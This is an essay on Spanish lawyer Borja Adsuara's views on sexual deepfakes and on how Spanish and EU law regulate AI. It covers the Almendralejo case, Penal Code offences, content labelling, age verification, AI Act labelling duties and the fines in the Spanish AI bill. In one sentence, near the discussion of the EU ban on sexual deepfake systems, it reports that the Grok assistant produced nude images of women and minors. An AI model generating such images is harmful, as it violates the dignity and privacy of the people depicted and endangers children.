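# Borja Adsuara on deepfakes and the regulation of artificial intelligence in Spain

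## Who Borja Adsuara is and which laws he discusses

Borja Adsuara Varela is a Spanish lawyer, university teacher and consultant who specialises in digital law and comments on how Spain regulates technology. Many of his comments on artificial intelligence (AI) concern deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or audio recordings, made or altered with AI, that show a person doing or saying something they did not. A sexual deepfake shows an identifiable person, without their consent, naked or in a sexual act.

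The fullest statement of his views dates from 9 November 2023, when he met the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía (Audiovisual Council of Andalusia), an independent authority that oversees broadcasting in the region. According to the Council's minutes, he said that the legal and technological tools for fighting the unwanted effects of AI already exist, and that Spain does not need a special law for each new technology. Readers can check this claim about Spanish law if they know roughly what the laws are and how far to trust the minutes.

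### Career and commentary

The Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía lists Borja Adsuara as a professor, lawyer and consultant with a doctorate in philosophy of law. He taught digital law at Villanueva University, according to *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a 2022 book of legal commentary edited by the constitutional lawyer Cotino Hueso.

Adsuara has also held public office as director general of Red.es, the state-owned body that runs many of Spain's digital programmes. The official gazette, BOE (2013), carries a notice about the body's 2012 accounts that he signed as director general on 9 July 2013. By 30 August the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2013) was reporting that the board had replaced him with César Miralles, until then the finance director, so Adsuara left that summer. A Red.es report on its first ten years names him as director general, so he was in office around that anniversary,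 but it does not give the date he took over. The job was a sizeable one, as Miralles spoke on arriving of a national Digital Agenda with 2 billion euros behind it.

The Council minutes mention another post, director general for the Development of the Information Society, without dates. It comes up while Adsuara is praising Autocontrol, the advertising industry's self-regulation body, whose agreement dates from his time in that job. He therefore knows first-hand the model he recommends for online content, and he has some stake in its reputation.

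Adsuara's press commentary includes an article on the Constitution and the internet in *El País* (9 December 2016) and two on freedom of expression in the online paper *Bez* (25 December 2016 and 26 March 2017). In June 2020 he wrote two columns for *La Información*, one on Donald Trump and social networks (3 June) and one on the planned Charter of Digital Rights (17 June). Four of these five pieces have "freedom of expression" in the title. He raised the same concern at the Andalusian meeting, where, according to the minutes, he warned that the response to AI-altered photographs could bring in censorship like that of autocratic regimes. Someone with this concern will tend to prefer applying existing offences to creating new controls on content.

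### How good the Council minutes are

On 9 November 2023, Adsuara met the content committee of a regulator, the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía. The committee had begun to look at AI after the Almendralejo case, in which teenage boys circulated fake nudes of girls they knew. It consulted four experts in separate meetings, starting with Adsuara. The Council later put the minutes of all four meetings and its own study of programs that produce fake nudes in one report on AI.

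The minutes paraphrase Adsuara's contributions in the third person, referring to him as "BA". The wording is therefore that of whoever wrote them, and they may not preserve every qualification he made. A later list of conclusions condenses his contribution further, to five bullet points.

Someone also edited the text after the event. Adsuara's remarks on the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, include the statement that the regulation "has entered into force" in February 2024 and that Spain is visibly late in preparing for it. He could not have said that at the event in November 2023. Perhaps he predicted the delay and the drafter changed his verbs to the past tense, or perhaps the drafter added the complaint. Either way, the sentence is weak evidence of what he said that day. The list of conclusions adds to the confusion because it mentions only "the new European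 Regulation" of February 2024, which a hurried reader could mistake for the EU's law on AI. That law did not enter into force until August 2024.

The same report also wrongly dates the committee's decision to study the nude-generating programs to 8 February 2023. The decision was a response to the Almendralejo case, which came months later, and the study ran from 12 to 26 February 2024. The year is presumably a typo, but it suggests that nobody checked the dates very carefully.

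The minutes are still useful. His main positions appear both in the account of the meeting and in the conclusions, and several are specific, down to the number of an article in the Penal Code. It seems reasonable to rely on the minutes for his broad arguments, but not for his exact words or anything that depends on a date. He also made these remarks three years ago, before the EU had settled the final text of its AI law.

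### The Charter of Digital Rights

Adsuara had already taken part in an official attempt to work out how old rights apply to new technology. In June 2020 the Spanish government convened a group of experts to draft a Charter of Digital Rights, and ESMARTCITY (2020) listed him among the members. The acknowledgements in Gobierno de España's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021) name him as one of five *ponentes* (rapporteurs), alongside the coordinator, Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, and twelve other experts.

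The government adopted the Charter in July 2021 as a frame of reference for future bills and public policy (ESMARTCITY, 2021). The Charter is not legally binding, as its preamble states, and it leaves existing statutes in place. Its stated purpose was to outline how existing fundamental rights apply in digital settings, without creating new ones. Anyone who wants to enforce a right in the Charter therefore has to find a statute that grants it.

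Section XXV deals directly with AI. AI must centre on people and their dignity, pursue the common good and do no harm. Those who develop and run AI systems must respect the right not to be discriminated against, and conditions are to be set for transparency, auditability, explainability, traceability and human oversight. People may ask for a human to intervene and challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially.

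The provisions on public administration, in section XVIII, are more exacting. When an authority uses AI in a procedure, citizens have a right to know:

- what data the system uses and what its margin of error is;
- whether its output decides the matter or only informs the decision;
- the reasons for the decision, in language they can understand.

People must make discretionary decisions unless the law provides otherwise and includes safeguards. Authorities must also assess the impact on digital rights when they design algorithms for automated or semi-automated decisions.

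The Charter does not mention deepfakes by name, but two of its provisions are relevant to them. Under Section II, nobody may control, manipulate or impersonate another person's identity against their will. Section XV encourages platforms to adopt protocols for telling users, among other things, whether an automated process produced information without human intervention. This resembles the later AI-origin label, a notice that content was generated or altered by AI. The Charter also favours age verification and industry self-regulation, both of which Adsuara recommended to the Andalusian council two years later.

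The Charter gives no basis for attributing those clauses to Adsuara. According to a footnote on its first page of text, the members did not necessarily agree on every proposal, and the result does not commit any of them individually. The minutes of the council's meeting on 28 November 2023 record another of the rapporteurs, Ricard Martínez, as saying that the group had argued a good deal over the concept of digital identity. They contain no comparable remark from Adsuara.

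Adsuara's chapter on the finished Charter, in the volume edited by Cotino Hueso, is about the right to use a pseudonym. The Charter allows pseudonyms where a service does not need to identify the user and a court can have the user's identity revealed. Cotino Hueso wrote the book's chapter on AI.

The closest thing to a comment on AI and the Charter is *Unos Derechos Digitales para la nueva realidad*, an article published in 2020 in Telos, the Telefónica foundation's magazine, while the group was still at work. Adsuara very probably wrote it, since its reference list consists entirely of his own columns. The writer argues that a charter drafted in 2020 has to take account of AI and big data, because the threats to citizens are no longer those of twenty years earlier. The writer also argues that the charter should not hold back these technologies or the economy built on them, and that governments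 or industry should not hand it down as a "granted charter", the Spanish historical term for concessions that a king made of his own will. The article is about what the Charter ought to do and does not assess the AI provisions that the government later adopted.

If Adsuara wrote the article, it shows how he tends to approach legal questions. Its central claim is that existing fundamental rights should be adapted and no new ones need to be invented. The writer draws on Antonio Pérez, a Jesuit of the school of Francisco Suárez, who held that the law really protects liberty, which attaches to different goods (health, money, honour) as circumstances change. That reasoning is close to the view that an old criminal offence can cover a new kind of image.

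Later work on the Charter has been mostly administrative. The government set up a Digital Rights Observatory within a programme worth 10.83 million euros, and Red.es, the body Adsuara once ran, contributes up to 80% of that sum (ESMARTCITY, 2025). In May 2026, Red.es was still amending its agreements with outside partners to put the Charter into practice (BOE, 2026).

### The laws and bodies involved

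The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems, and it sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Other uses must be disclosed, so that people can tell when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Most remaining uses, such as spam filters, carry few or no obligations. General-purpose models have separate rules. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it applies in Spain without needing a Spanish law, though Spain has to decide who enforces it.

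Much of that work falls to AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. The government approved its founding decree in August 2023, less than three months before Adsuara's meeting in Andalusia, so the agency barely existed in practice when he spoke. It is based in A Coruña, and Ignasi Belda became its director general in June 2024. ESMARTCITY (2024) listed advice, training and public awareness among the agency's tasks, alongside supervision.

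Criminal courts in Spain can punish only conduct that a statute already describes, and they may not extend an offence by analogy to similar conduct. Whether they can punish a new way of hurting people therefore depends on how the existing offences are worded. The Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía points to article 189 of the Penal Code, on child pornography, and article 197, on privacy. It adds article 197 ter, which covers programs made for committing privacy offences. It considers this article applicable to the companies behind undressing apps, such as ClothOff, which are built to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

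A victim can also go to the civil courts. Organic Law 1/1982 protects the rights to honour, personal and family privacy, and one's own image, which the Constitution recognises together. The claimant does not have to prove a crime. A court that finds an unlawful intrusion can order it to stop and award damages, and the law presumes harm once the claimant has proved the intrusion. But the victim has to bring the case, which means knowing whom to sue and being able to pay for it.

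Two organic bills would change the current law. The Spanish AI bill, on the good use and governance of AI, went to Congress in May 2026. The Minors bill, on protecting minors in digital environments, would add a sexual deepfake offence to the Penal Code. Parliament was then dissolved before the general election of 29 November 2026. Under article 207 of the standing orders of Congress, dissolution ends all unfinished business except what the Constitution reserves for the Permanent Deputation, a small group of members that covers the gap between parliaments and handles matters such as emergency decrees. The exception does not cover bills such as these, so any still before Congress at dissolution lapse.

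When a bill lapses, the new government must approve the text and send it to Congress again, or a parliamentary group must table it as its own proposal. Amendments and committee work then start over. An organic law also needs an absolute majority in Congress, 176 of 350 votes, in a final vote on the whole text, so a government without a majority cannot count on passing one. The AI Act, the Penal Code and Organic Law 1/1982 remain in force. Until a new parliament acts, people harmed by sexual deepfakes must rely on existing offences and civil claims, as Adsuara argued from in 2023.

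## Whether existing criminal law covers sexual deepfakes

The case that led the Andalusian council to consult Adsuara is the best test of his view that existing law is enough. In August or September 2023, a group of boys in Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura, used AI programs to make fake nudes of twenty local girls aged eleven to fifteen. In June 2024, a juvenile court dealt with the boys under the ordinary Penal Code. An adult victim would have a harder time under the code, and how much harder depends on which article a court applies.

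### The Almendralejo judgment

In *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?*, Sánchez Benítez (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Jaén, describes the facts that the court found. The boys got at least two programs through links on Telegram, the site clothoff.io and "CLF 2 bot". They copied photographs from the girls' social media profiles and used the programs to join the faces to other people's naked bodies, in poses that emphasised the sexual organs. Then they shared the images in two WhatsApp groups. According to press reports, one girl swore to her parents that she had not done anything.

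In judgment 86/2024 of 20 June 2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz held fifteen minors responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment (article 173.1) and twenty of child pornography (article 189). It found degrading treatment because the images had caused the girls "humiliation and distress". Article 189 applied because its definition of child pornography includes realistic fake images of a minor's sexual organs made for mainly sexual purposes.

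The judge gave the boys a year of supervised freedom, a juvenile form of probation, with sex education and training on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. They got their phones back only after a factory reset, and they had to pay the costs of the case.

This was an agreed judgment, in which the defence accepts the charges, so nobody argued before the judge that the two articles did not apply. It also came from a single lower court, which other courts need not follow. The judgment does support Adsuara's general position, since prosecutors obtained it without a new law. But the court did not use article 197, the only article Adsuara mentions by number in the minutes.

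### Extending the child pornography rule to adults

The Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía's minutes record two separate legal claims by Adsuara. He said that the Penal Code already contains a perfectly valid instrument, which for now applies only to simulated child pornography, and that removing the restriction to minors would be enough. That instrument must be article 189. He also said that article 197, on privacy, already applies to criminal uses of AI because it refers to technical devices that reproduce images.

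Only the claim about article 197 describes current law. Extending article 189 to adults would require a reform, so by proposing it Adsuara conceded that current law has a gap. The Council's list of conclusions omits this proposal, so anyone who reads only the list will think he wanted no change.

The Almendralejo case showed that the law can protect a 14-year-old victim without the reform, although not every scholar is happy with the result. Jareño Leal (2024), in *El derecho a la imagen íntima y el Código penal*, points out that Spain had a provision that fitted these cases well until 2015. Article 189.7 punished pornographic material that used a minor's altered voice or image, with a lighter penalty than for real child pornography. Parliament repealed it when adopting the EU's definition of child pornography. She reads the present wording, "realistic images of a minor", as referring to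 wholly artificial images, which leaves it unclear whether the law covers a real face on a false body.

Spain's public prosecutors took the opposite view in a 2015 circular. They argued that if the law punishes realistic images of children who do not exist, it must also punish the abuse of a real child's image. The law's wording seems to favour the prosecutors, since a composite picture of a real girl is still a realistic image of a minor. Jareño Leal also objects that the basic offence carries the same penalty whether or not a child took part in anything sexual, which is harder to answer.

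Article 189 does not help adult victims today, and amending it to do so would be harder than it sounds in the minutes. Pornography with consenting adults is lawful, so Parliament would have to add a condition about consent that the rule on children does not need. Article 189 also covers people who make or possess the material, and the basic offence carries one to five years in prison. If the same rule applied to adults, it could criminalise someone who produced a fake and never showed it to anybody. Adsuara may have wanted that, or he may only have meant that the definition of a realistic image should cover everyone.

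### Whether article 197 covers a false image

Article 197 protects adults and children alike, so no reform would be necessary if it covered sexual deepfakes. Adsuara relies on the reference in article 197.1 to technical devices for listening, transmission, recording or reproduction of sound or images. This wording dates from a 1994 amendment of the previous Penal Code, which punished anyone who used such devices to discover another person's secrets or private life. Because the wording does not name any particular device, it can cover cameras invented after 1994, and Adsuara reads it as covering AI programs too.

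Jareño Leal argues that the device does not matter, because article 197.1 protects only true images. She compares a sexual deepfake to a forged letter, which does not reveal the secrets of the person whose signature is on it. The body in the deepfake is not the victim's, so the viewer learns nothing about her private life. She adds that the article punishes people who get past someone's defences to obtain an image, whereas most deepfakes are made from photographs that anyone can see. Both points would apply to an adult as well as to the Almendralejo girls. Sánchez Benítez also rejects applying article 197, arguing that false content exposes no real intimacy.

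A 2012 decision by the provincial court in Seville supports the same conclusion. A man had doctored footage of a television presenter to show her breasts and underwear, and had posted it on YouTube and a pornographic site. The court acquitted him of privacy offences under other paragraphs of article 197. Jareño Leal thinks the acquittal was correct and that the presenter should have brought a case for insult or a civil claim.

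Ricard Martínez, who had worked on the Charter with Adsuara, told the Council that waiting for special legislation was neither necessary nor desirable when existing law already offered valid tools. He anticipated the objection that a synthetic picture is not the victim's own image, and answered that people who see a person's face on a naked body, however imaginary, connect the body with that person. Adsuara likewise held that the harm to the victim is exactly the same whether the image is real or only realistic. If privacy means control over how others see one's body, it should not matter much whose body is in the picture.

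The Supreme Court has also read article 197 broadly. Paragraph 7 punishes people who spread intimate images that they "obtained" with the victim's consent in a private place. In judgment 699/2022, the court applied it to a man who forwarded a topless photograph that his former partner had taken herself and sent to him. The majority refused to hold to the literal wording, which it called defective. Two judges dissented, arguing that courts may not widen an offence to correct the legislator's drafting, and Jareño Leal agrees with them.

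A court that reasoned like the majority might accept Adsuara's reading of article 197, but the photograph in that case was genuine. To cover an invented nude, judges would have to change both what the offence protects and how an offender obtains the image, which looks very close to the extension by analogy that criminal law forbids. Martínez relied on examples from child pornography and data protection, not article 197, so he supports Adsuara's general claim more than his reading of that article.

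Martínez correctly told the Council that a wholly invented picture contains no personal data, but that data protection law applies once someone adds features that identify a real person. In September 2025 it emerged that the Spanish data protection agency had fined one of the Almendralejo boys 2,000 euros, reduced to 1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. The agency reasoned that a person's image is personal data and that he had no lawful basis for using it. Sánchez Benítez suspects that this punished the boy twice for the same acts. Adult victims can also use this route, though it leads to an administrative penalty rather than a conviction.

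A conviction for a sexual deepfake of an adult would probably have to be for degrading treatment or serious insult, and scholars disagree about which is correct. Sánchez Benítez prefers degrading treatment, arguing that a sexual deepfake turns a person into an object. Jareño Leal thinks degrading treatment requires someone to act directly on a victim in their power. Her example is a YouTuber who tricked a homeless man into eating biscuits filled with toothpaste and posted the video. For deepfakes, she would charge serious insult under article 208, adding threats if the maker uses the image for blackmail.

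The choice of offence matters to the victim because degrading treatment can bring up to two years in prison, while insult brings a fine and she has to start the prosecution herself. An adult can probably find an offence that fits, but she cannot be sure which one a court will accept. This uncertainty weakens the argument that the necessary legal tools already exist.

### Swarm crime and the role of parents

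According to the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía's minutes, Adsuara divided these offences into two acts. First someone creates and spreads the picture, and then a crowd harasses the victim, with social networks multiplying the effect. He thought the harassment did more damage and drove some people to suicide, citing the example of a woman who worked for the truck maker Iveco. He called it *delito en enjambre* (swarm crime) and said it was worse than an attack by a pack and in practice impossible to prosecute, because nobody can convict thousands of people.

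"Swarm crime" is Adsuara's description, not an offence in the Penal Code. It is plausible that the second stage usually does the greater harm, but one suicide, in a case that involved a genuine video, does not establish this. If he is right, his claim that existing law is sufficient is less reassuring, because even an offence that fitted deepfakes perfectly would leave most of the people responsible unpunished.

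Existing law can limit the spread of an image without convicting everyone who shares it. Jareño Leal points to article 13 of the Criminal Procedure Act, under which a judge can order the provisional removal of illegal content. The data protection agency also has a priority channel for getting sexual images taken down. Article 197.7 sets a fine for people who receive an intimate image and pass it on, but on her reading it does not cover the usual deepfake, which puts a real face on a false body.

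Adsuara emphasized prevention. He wanted families to hear a harsher message, that making these images is a serious crime even though children may think it is a game. Parents may have to pay for the damage even if their child is under fourteen, the age at which criminal responsibility begins in Spain.

The Almendralejo judgment illustrates that warning poorly because it does not mention compensation. Sánchez Benítez found this surprising and did not know whether the families had given up their claims or kept them for another court. The data protection agency can still act against younger children, however. In October 2025 it issued a formal warning to a 13-year-old boy who had circulated a sexual deepfake of a girl.

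Adsuara also said that parents may look at a child's phone when they suspect a crime by or against the child, and that case law supports this. Martínez was more cautious and thought that constant monitoring could harm a child's development. The two views are compatible, because Adsuara's exception depends on suspicion. In practice, however, many parents suspect nothing. In the Council's 2023 survey, 51.2% of respondents said they used no parental controls on children's internet access at home. Three in four of those with children in their care believed that the children did not share personal data or watch pornography online.

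### Banning and blocking undressing apps

The Council placed the main responsibility on the companies that sell undressing apps. One of its members, Rísquez, asked Adsuara how such programs could be openly available when their names revealed their purpose. According to the minutes, he answered that it would be unreasonable to ban general tools that include AI, such as Photoshop, but that ClothOff and similar apps were different because they existed to commit crimes. He said the Penal Code would allow Spain to ban them and block their use in the country, as with any device whose main purpose is crime. He compared this with the government's blocking of pages that advertise prostitution.

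The distinction is sensible, and even Aníbal Astobiza, a philosopher who told the Council that the EU regulates too much, agreed that these particular apps should be illegal. The Council's tests also suggest that the apps' purpose is not hard to identify. The undressing apps explicitly offered images of women, and they did not produce realistic male bodies when staff uploaded pictures of men.

Some products are harder to classify. Users of face-swapping programs supply both the face and the body and can make almost anything. Other sites combined undressing with pornography generated from scratch, which does not have to show a real person.

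Article 197 ter, on which the Council relied, covers only programs designed or adapted mainly for privacy offences. This matches Adsuara's test of main purpose and would exclude Photoshop. But the article applies only if making or sharing a sexual deepfake is a privacy offence. If Jareño Leal is right about article 197, the case against the companies under article 197 ter also fails, and the Penal Code has no equivalent rule for programs made for insult or degrading treatment.

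Blocking is more likely to work. Article 13 of the Criminal Procedure Act also lets a judge suspend services that offer illegal content, and block them if they are abroad. The power to block foreign services is essential because the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía found that none of the web apps it analysed was hosted or registered in Spain. Toronto and Reykjavik were the most common locations, and others included Kuala Lumpur and Nassau. The report gives the number of apps as 21 in one passage and 18 in others, without explaining the difference. Half of the sites switched to Spanish based on the user's location, which made them easier for Spanish customers to use.

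A Spanish prosecutor would need help from other countries to reach these companies, but a judge could order Spanish internet providers to block a site. Blocking clothoff.io, however, would not stop a bot that runs inside a messaging service. The Almendralejo boys found their programs through Telegram, and the name of one program suggests it is such a bot. Blocking Telegram would affect the kind of general tool that Adsuara wanted to leave alone.

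### The proposed article 173 bis

Politicians were already considering a new offence when Adsuara met the Council. On 13 October 2023 the left-wing parliamentary group Sumar had proposed treating AI simulations of a person's image or voice as a form of insult. The government chose a different approach in the Minors bill, which began as a draft in June 2024 (León Alapont, *Lineamientos de política criminal y técnica legislativa*, 2025). According to ensegundos.do's *España castigará los videos sexuales falsos elaborados con IA* (2025), the cabinet sent the bill to Congress in March 2025 and described it as a first in Europe.

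Despite the bill's name, the new article 173 bis would also protect adults. It would punish anyone who spreads, shows or hands over a realistic simulation of a person's body or voice, made with AI or other technology, that places the person in a sexual or seriously degrading situation. The penalty would be one to two years in prison, or at least eighteen months if the offender uses the internet or other media to make the material available to many people.

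The bill would close the gap for adults that Adsuara acknowledged. He proposed widening the child pornography rule, but the bill would instead create a separate offence against moral integrity, alongside degrading treatment. It would not punish people who only make or keep a deepfake of an adult. Adsuara also warned against a law for a single technology. The bill is not quite that, since the words "other technology" would let courts apply it to whatever replaces today's AI programs.

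The bill would also require an intention to damage the victim's moral integrity. That intention could be hard to prove in cases like Almendralejo because, as Adsuara observed, teenagers often think they are playing a game. A defence lawyer would surely argue this.

Sánchez Benítez considers the offence unnecessary, since courts can already punish degrading treatment and the maximum sentence would be the same, though he allows that it might have some symbolic value. Jareño Leal, writing before the government's draft, favoured an express offence so that courts would classify these cases consistently, but she wanted it among the offences against honour. Her case is stronger where the victims are adults, because the two scholars disagree on which existing offence applies and a clear rule would settle the matter.

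Adsuara spoke seven months before the first draft, so he was not commenting on article 173 bis. No later comment by him on the offence has been found, and it is unclear whether he would support it now.

Congress never voted on article 173 bis, which is still only a proposal in December 2026. On 29 September 2026, the members drafting the final text still expected to continue "in the coming weeks", as Europa Press' *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales* (2026) reported. A week later a decree dissolved parliament, and elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) and laSexta's *Las leyes del Gobierno que decaen por el adelanto electoral* (2026) listed the bill on protecting minors online among those that lapsed. A separate reform of the civil law on honour, which also dealt with deepfakes, had gone to Congress only in July, according to Europa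 Press' *El Gobierno envía al Congreso la reforma del Derecho al Honor* (2026).

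## Labelling, age checks and the supervision of AI

Criminal law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, whereas Adsuara's other proposals to the Andalusian council concern the moment before a child opens a page or a video. He wanted content to carry a description, users to prove their age, and an industry body to settle disputes. The AI Act also requires a kind of label, but for a different purpose. The two are easy to confuse because Spanish uses the word *etiquetado* for both.

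### A label like the one on food

Adsuara presented his scheme as a way to apply the Digital Services Act. According to the minutes of the Consejo Audiovisual de Andalucía, he placed it between censorship by the social networks and the powers of the CNMC, Spain's markets and competition regulator, which also supervises television and video platforms. He recommended co-regulation, in which an industry body administers the rules under a framework that the state sets or backs.

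Under the scheme, an AI program examines a piece of content and describes what is in it. The description becomes a compulsory content-rating label, like the ingredients list on packaged food. Parents then set their own filters because, as Adsuara put it, not all sensibilities are the same. One family might allow the violence in a war film but block sex scenes, while another might do the opposite. He based his confidence on his experience with ratings for television and video games. He also said that iCmedia, a federation of media users' associations, was already working on such labels with several AI companies.

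AI matters here because a committee that can rate a year's cinema releases can't rate everything people upload in an afternoon. More detailed labels, which could distinguish an anatomy lesson from pornography, would also address a complaint by Ricard Martínez, who told the Council that today's parental controls are crude and can stop children from reaching scientific material.

Adsuara wanted sector bodies to handle complaints about incorrect labels out of court, on the model of Autocontrol, whose members are advertisers, agencies and media companies. At Autocontrol, a jury of outside experts rules on complaints about advertisements, and staff check advertisements before publication if the advertiser asks. Adsuara credited it with almost eliminating problem advertising, though the minutes contain no figures. He expected a similar body for content to give everyone more legal certainty and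 save public money.

The saving mattered to Adsuara because he thought the CNMC was short of resources. It was the presumed national coordinator for the Digital Services Act, but according to the minutes, he complained that nobody had amended its statute for the new role or decided what bodies like the Andalusian council would do. When the Council's president asked whether Spain needed a national audiovisual council, Adsuara mentioned the debate over the CNMC's structure and said he trusted that self-regulation and co-regulation would develop.

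This model suits advertising because advertisers need media outlets to carry their work, and an outlet can refuse an advertisement that the jury has ruled against. Online content, however, comes from millions of people who have signed no code. The large platforms could join a sector body, which would cover much of what children watch, but the operator of an undressing app hosted in Nassau has no reason to join. A sector body could handle routine complaints instead of the CNMC, but a public authority would still need the power to block the worst sites.

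The scheme also relies heavily on parents. Many homes use no parental controls, and a better filter would have no effect there unless it were on by default.

### Proof of age

Adsuara said that labels and age ratings make no sense without an effective way to verify age. A parent can set up the family tablet, but a child can also use a friend's phone, where an "18" label only provides information and may even attract the child.

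In the Council's tests of undressing apps, 13 of 18 web apps had no age warning. The other five let in anyone who clicked to say they were an adult.

According to the minutes, Adsuara favoured electronic identification through trusted third parties, which would issue a digital certificate based on a register of personal attributes. In a typical system, a user proves their age once to an organisation that can check it, such as a public body that already has their date of birth. The organisation signs a digital statement that the holder is over 18. A website checks the signature and lets the user in without learning their name or birthday. Adsuara valued this privacy because people now give personal data, sometimes including biometric data, to the big internet companies for nothing.

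The Council's president said the French regulator had made more progress with third-party certificates. Martínez suggested working through the phone companies, which know who pays for a line but not who uses it. If they recorded the user's age, they could restrict a child's line automatically. That would be easier for parents than a certificate, but it would not help when the child switched to the home wi-fi.

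Neither method stops a child who borrows a parent's unlocked phone, and a certificate works only on sites that ask for it. It would probably do most good on the big social networks, which regulators can reach. Three in five respondents to the Council's survey said the children in their care had accounts on these networks. The certificate would not help an adult victim of a sexual deepfake, because the abuser can prove his age.

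### The AI-origin label

Article 50 of the AI Act requires notices about how content was made, whereas Adsuara's labels would describe what it contains. A nature documentary with AI-generated scenes could be suitable for all ages and still need an AI-origin label. A pornographic film with real actors would need an adult rating but no AI-origin label. A sexual deepfake would need both, though labelling it would not make it lawful.

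The article imposes these duties:

- Companies that make chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious.
- Companies that make generators of audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its artificial origin.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell those people.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same goes for AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

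The marking duty does not cover tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially change the original. There are exceptions for uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the duty to disclose a deepfake is limited to a notice that does not spoil the work.

Article 50 does not require private individuals to disclose that they used AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who sends an unlabelled fake nude to a WhatsApp group therefore does not break the article, but the company behind the app that generated the image does if it fails to mark it. On Adsuara's view of the harm, a label would hardly have helped the girls in Almendralejo.

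Under the Act's original timetable, Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. The proposal did not postpone the article's other duties, including the duty to disclose deepfakes. The deadline for the older systems depends on the final amendments.

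No statement by Adsuara on the AI Act, the Spanish AI bill, its fines or AESIA was found, though he comments often in the press and may well have made some. The comparisons between his proposals and these laws are therefore not his own.

### The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems

The 2026 amendments also extend the list of banned AI systems. On 7 May 2026, the EU agreed to add two bans to the existing eight, on a Spanish initiative that France supported, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). The ministry describes one as a ban on selling, putting into service or using AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. It does not specify the other, which presumably covers AI child pornography, listed in La Moncloa's slides, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026).

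As the ministry describes it, the ban covers undressing apps throughout the EU, whether the victim is a child or an adult. It would also avoid the dispute over whether a false nude invades someone's privacy. But the ministry was describing a political agreement, and the ban's exact scope depends on the wording of the final regulation.

Adsuara would not have banned general tools, but the scandal that led to the EU ban involved one. Grok, the assistant on the social network X, had produced nudes of women and minors. The ban goes further than his position if it covers any system capable of making such images, but is close to it if it exempts general tools that have reasonable safeguards.

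### Fines in the Spanish AI bill

The AI Act leaves each country to set most of the penalties. The ministry explains that under Spanish law, an authority can impose a fine only if a statute defines the infringement, the penalty and the procedure. One of the main purposes of the Spanish AI bill was to provide that statute.

The bill did not invent a labelling duty of its own. The version in the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), treats a breach of Article 50 as a serious infringement, whether a company fails to mark its generator's output or a user fails to disclose a deepfake. Its maximum fines are:

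| Infringement | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company, if higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned AI system | €35 million | 7% of world turnover |
| Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million | 3% |
| Serious infringements, including missing AI-origin labels | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Minor infringements | €500,000 | 0.5% |

The 2025 draft had harsher penalties for unlabelled deepfakes, with fines of 500,000 to 7.5 million euros, or between 1% and 2% of world turnover, according to Crónica Económica. The 2026 text dropped the minimum and halved the top percentage to 1%, so the maximum for a platform with a turnover of 10 billion euros fell from 200 million to 100 million. Small companies can receive the lower of the fixed and percentage limits, so a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros might face a fine of no more than 20,000. The AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million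 euros or 3% of turnover for the same breach.

In the best-known criticism of the plan, *Multas millonarias por deepfakes*, the technology commentator Enrique Dans (2025) wrote that companies could pay up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover for failing to label AI content properly. That is the maximum for banned systems, and the maximum for a missing label was about a fifth of it. Dans accepted that the aim looked commendable "on paper", given the spread of disinformation and increasingly sophisticated deepfakes, which suggests that he doubted how the plan would work in practice more than he doubted its aim.

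Fines of any size may do little to prevent deception, because people who set out to deceive will not label their work, and many are anonymous or abroad. The fines would fall mainly on identifiable companies that tried to comply and made a mistake. Companies also had little guidance at first. La Voz reported in *La ley de gobernanza de IA de España obligará a etiquetar* that the draft did not explain what counted as a proper label, and that the digital minister, Óscar López, had left this to AESIA.

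The government argues that regulation and innovation do not compete. López called Spain a world leader in both adopting and regulating AI. The ministry also stressed that authorities could adjust a fine according to how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate or repeated, with reductions for companies that paid early or corrected the breach. The AI Act also obliges Spain to have some kind of penalties. The government's case is strongest for the companies that make generators, because there are fewer of them and one mark built into a popular program covers millions of images.

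### AESIA and the other authorities

The bill would have put AESIA in charge of Article 50. It gave the agency several of the banned practices too, along with most high-risk systems in education and employment. Other authorities would have supervised the fields they already knew:

- the data protection agencies, for border control and some uses of biometrics;
- the General Council of the Judiciary, for AI in the courts and law enforcement;
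- the Bank of Spain and the securities regulator, for credit scoring;
- the insurance directorate, for pricing life and health insurance.

La Moncloa calls AESIA the *árbitro* (referee) of this system in its slides. The agency would have run a single point of contact for complaints, passed information to the EU and published every authority's fines. Anyone could have complained, but a complaint would not have made the victim a party to the case against the company.

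Under the bill, if a product regulator told AESIA that it lacked the staff or money to supervise AI, AESIA would have taken over until the regulator could do so. Adsuara had much the same worry about the CNMC, but he wanted to pass work to an industry body, while the bill would have passed it to another public agency. The bill's choice seems better for the AI-origin label, because checking whether a company has marked its images is largely a technical task that an inspector can do. An industry jury has more to offer on matters of judgement, such as whether a scene is too violent for a ten-year-old.

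The bill also set no penalty for breaking the new ban on sexual deepfake systems, because its article on banned practices listed only the original eight. AESIA would still have supervised the ban by default. Congress could have added a penalty by amendment, for which the deadline was 30 June 2026.

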